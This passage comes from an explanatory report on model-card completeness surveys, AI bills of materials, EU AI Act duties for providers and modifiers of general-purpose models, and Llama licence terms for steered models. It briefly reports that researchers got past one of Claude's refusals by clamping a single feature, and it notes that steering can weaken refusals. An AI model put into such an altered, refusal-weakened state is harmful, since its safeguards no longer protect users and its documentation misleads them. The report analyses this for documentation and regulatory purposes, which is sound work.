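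A much smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), shows how much the selection of cards can matter. It covered five cards that earlier researchers had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones assessed the risks of using the model. All ten described the data, training or evaluation, but none explained how the developers protected the model against outside threats.

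The coding rules also differ, but a strict reading of Hugging Face's template can't explain the 99%. Four annotators checked each of Kadasi and colleagues' cards against the template's 39 fields, and they marked information as partial, not missing, if they found it under another heading or in a linked paper.

Empty headings might explain some of the difference. Hugging Face's template has a placeholder under the heading "Out-of-Scope Use", and a developer can publish the card without replacing it. Under Kadasi and colleagues' rules, such a field contains no information. Mamirov and colleagues had a middle category for superficial statements, "mentioned only", which they counted as present. If they put placeholders in that category, their figure would be too high.

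The 60% figure is somewhat doubtful. Mamirov and colleagues give it directly after writing that several categories fell below 50%, as though it were an example. With only 100 cards, it would also have a margin of error of about 10 points even if they had sampled at random.

Wu and colleagues' result for 18 popular cards is closer to the higher figure. A keyword search found text about intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but a card needed only one of these to count. The sample is also small, so the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41% to 87%.

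So the 99% figure is a reasonable guide to little-used text classifiers, and the 60% figure may be roughly right for better-known models, but neither is an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole.

### A zero that probably comes from the software

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of what a model consists of and where it came from. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The "intendedUse" field was empty in every record, which looks even worse than the first two results.

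A true zero is very hard to believe. If even one card in 1,000 stated an intended use, the count would be about 98. Kadasi and colleagues found at least some information on direct use in about 15% of their cards, and the same rate here would give nearly 14,700. Wu and colleagues also name a popular card, for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, that has a section on intended use.

Six other model-card fields were also at exactly zero, including "metric", although Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of their cards. The software evidently could fill some fields and not others. It extracted technical limitations for 16.7% of models and filled a separate "primaryPurpose" field for 99.99%.

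The program came from OWASP, an organisation that publishes free software-security tools and guidance. OWASP notes on the tool's page that much of the information about models is unstructured. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different section names in their sample, so a program that looks for a few fixed headings would miss most of them.

The zero therefore almost certainly reflects how the program extracts data, so it can't be used to estimate how many developers state an intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction logic may affect which fields appear, but still list intended use among the main gaps in developers' documentation.

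The result matters to companies that screen models automatically, because their software would detect no intended use in any of these models' cards, even those that describe it at length. Publishers of steered models can reduce this risk by using the template's standard headings.

### What a filled-in field leaves open

All these surveys measure whether a card includes a statement, not whether the statement is true. Google's card for Gemma Scope 2, for example, names the wrong model, but a survey of completeness would still count that field as filled.

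Kadasi and colleagues tried to check the performance scores reported on model cards. They tested models on public datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news, and about 88% of those with usable published scores did worse than their cards reported. The paper concludes that these developers overstated their models' performance, but the results don't show this, because few cards identified the test data and the team usually couldn't repeat the original test. A model whose card correctly reports a score of 0.90 on film reviews may score 0.70 on tweets.

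Checking a stated limit is harder still, because someone has to run the model outside it. Chae and colleagues complain that many cards warn only that a model "may generate harmful content". No test could contradict that warning. If a card instead reported "Refused 97 of 100 harmful requests at a coefficient of 8.5", an outsider could repeat the test and find that the claim is wrong.

The surveys also can't show whether anyone reads the cards. Kadasi and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.62) between a card's completeness and the model's number of downloads. Good cards may attract users, or developers may put more work into the cards of models that are already popular. Downloads are also a poor sign of reading, since many come from programs that never open the page. To find out whether people read the cards, a platform could show a model's main limitation to a random half of users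 before they download it, and later ask both halves what the model was unsuitable for.

### What the EU AI Act asks of model providers

Most of these fields are voluntary. The main exception is the EU AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, a provider placing such a model on the EU market has had to:

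- keep technical documentation of its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give developers who build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of models that were already on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027.

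None of these duties requires publishing a model card. The public may never see the documents produced under the first duty, but a card could meet part of the second. The Act's lists of required contents include the model's tasks, architecture, data and training compute, but not steering or evidence for causal claims.

The open-source exemption removes the first two duties, which cover test results and limits. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

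A restrictive licence can disqualify a model from the open-source exemption even if its weights are public. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence isn't free and open-source if it restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to request separate permission. Meta therefore probably can't rely on the exemption for this model.

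Two of the surveys could mislead readers about these rules. The four duties above start far below 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold for extra duties such as assessing systemic risks, but Chae and colleagues write that the Act's disclosure rules apply mainly to models above it. Mamirov and colleagues report 80% "compliance" for leading developers, but they based their scores partly on Annex IV of the Act, which lists the documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their figure therefore doesn't show how well those developers meet the duties for general-purpose models.

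The law's biggest changes in 2026 also concerned Annex IV. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay doesn't apply to general-purpose models. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining providers of these models in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

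### When a modifier becomes a provider

Somebody who steers Llama and publishes the result has changed a general-purpose model and may take on these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. Their duties then cover only the modification, so they could add a description of the changes and new training data to the existing documentation.

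A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, of which two are for running the model and four for working out how to adjust it. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1 8B's training run, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This figure is above the 10²³ operations at which the guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose. A third of that figure is 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

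Making a steering vector by averaging activations requires only running the model, at two operations per parameter per token. With 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, the total is

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁵

Ten times as much text would bring it to 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The table compares the smaller figure with some larger projects on the same model:

| Modification | Operations | Fraction of the threshold |
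|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from 100,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1/150,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/50,000 |
| SAE with 131,072 features trained on 1 billion tokens | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 1/11,000 |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1 |

The SAE row includes the compute used to collect the activations. Counting this at all is generous, since training an SAE doesn't change the model.

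If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models. Making the steering vector took about 20 million times less compute than that. The rule is only indicative, and a court could read the Act differently, but no plausible change to the fraction would put a steering vector over the threshold.

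Compute is a reasonable basis for sparing small developers from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Templeton and colleagues got past one of Claude's refusals by clamping a single feature. If somebody released an open model with a change like that built in, the original provider's documentation would still describe the unsteered model's refusals, and these rules would not require the modifier to correct it.

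Other parts of the Act can still apply. A hosted demonstration is an AI system as well as a model, and providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Open-source developers aren't exempt from that duty. The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though a chat page open to the general public might not qualify.

Thresholds can be even higher outside Europe. Chae and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law applies from 10²⁶ training operations, about 140 times the training compute of the model in the example.

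### Terms that come with the base model

A base model's licence applies however small the change to the model is. Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, for example, requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the licence and a "Notice" file with Meta's copyright line, and to display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, interface or document. If they have used Llama or its outputs to create or improve another AI model that they distribute, that model's name must begin with "Llama".

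Meta wrote these terms with fine-tuned models in mind, and they fit interpretability artefacts unevenly:

| Release | Relation to Llama | Likely effect of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Contains Meta's weights | All of them apply |
| Hosted chat page | A service that contains the weights | "Built with Llama" applies; the naming rule applies if steering creates a new model |
| SAE | A separate network trained on Llama's activations | The naming rule applies if activations count as outputs or results |
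| Steering vector | A few thousand numbers calculated from activations | Unclear, since it contains no weights and is hardly an AI model |

Llama Scope, the SAE collection that Ronge and colleagues used, has a name that would satisfy the rule. The Eiffel Tower Llama's name ends with "Llama" instead of starting with it, which matters only if adding a vector at run time creates a new model under the licence. A publisher can avoid the question by putting "Llama" first.

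Developers often drop such terms when they adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people adapt models, sometimes contrary to the original terms. For example, a model may move from Llama 3's licence to Apache 2.0, which lets people use and modify a work for any purpose. Someone who relabels a Llama model this way offers permissions they have no right to give, and a company that trusts the label may unknowingly break Meta's terms. Chae and colleagues describe a more careful case. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other developers' models on its own model's output, and these come under both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the original base models.

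Use policies, which list forbidden uses, are even easier to miss. Chae and colleagues counted one for only 21.2% of the top 500 models. They excluded Qwen's policy because Qwen's model cards and licences don't mention it. Qwen also releases most of its models under Apache 2.0, whose broad permissions conflict with a list of forbidden uses.

It is unclear how far courts would enforce any of these terms. Chae and colleagues point out that model weights may not qualify for copyright, because copyright requires human authorship, and that US courts have been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link. But someone releasing a steered Llama can comply with two text files, one line on the page and a suitable name, which is much less trouble than testing the terms in court.

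Llama's use policy, which the licence incorporates, forbids users to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. A publisher whose tests show that steering weakens refusals would therefore have to tell end users. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would not require this. But the term covers only known dangers, so a publisher who never ran the tests would have nothing to disclose.
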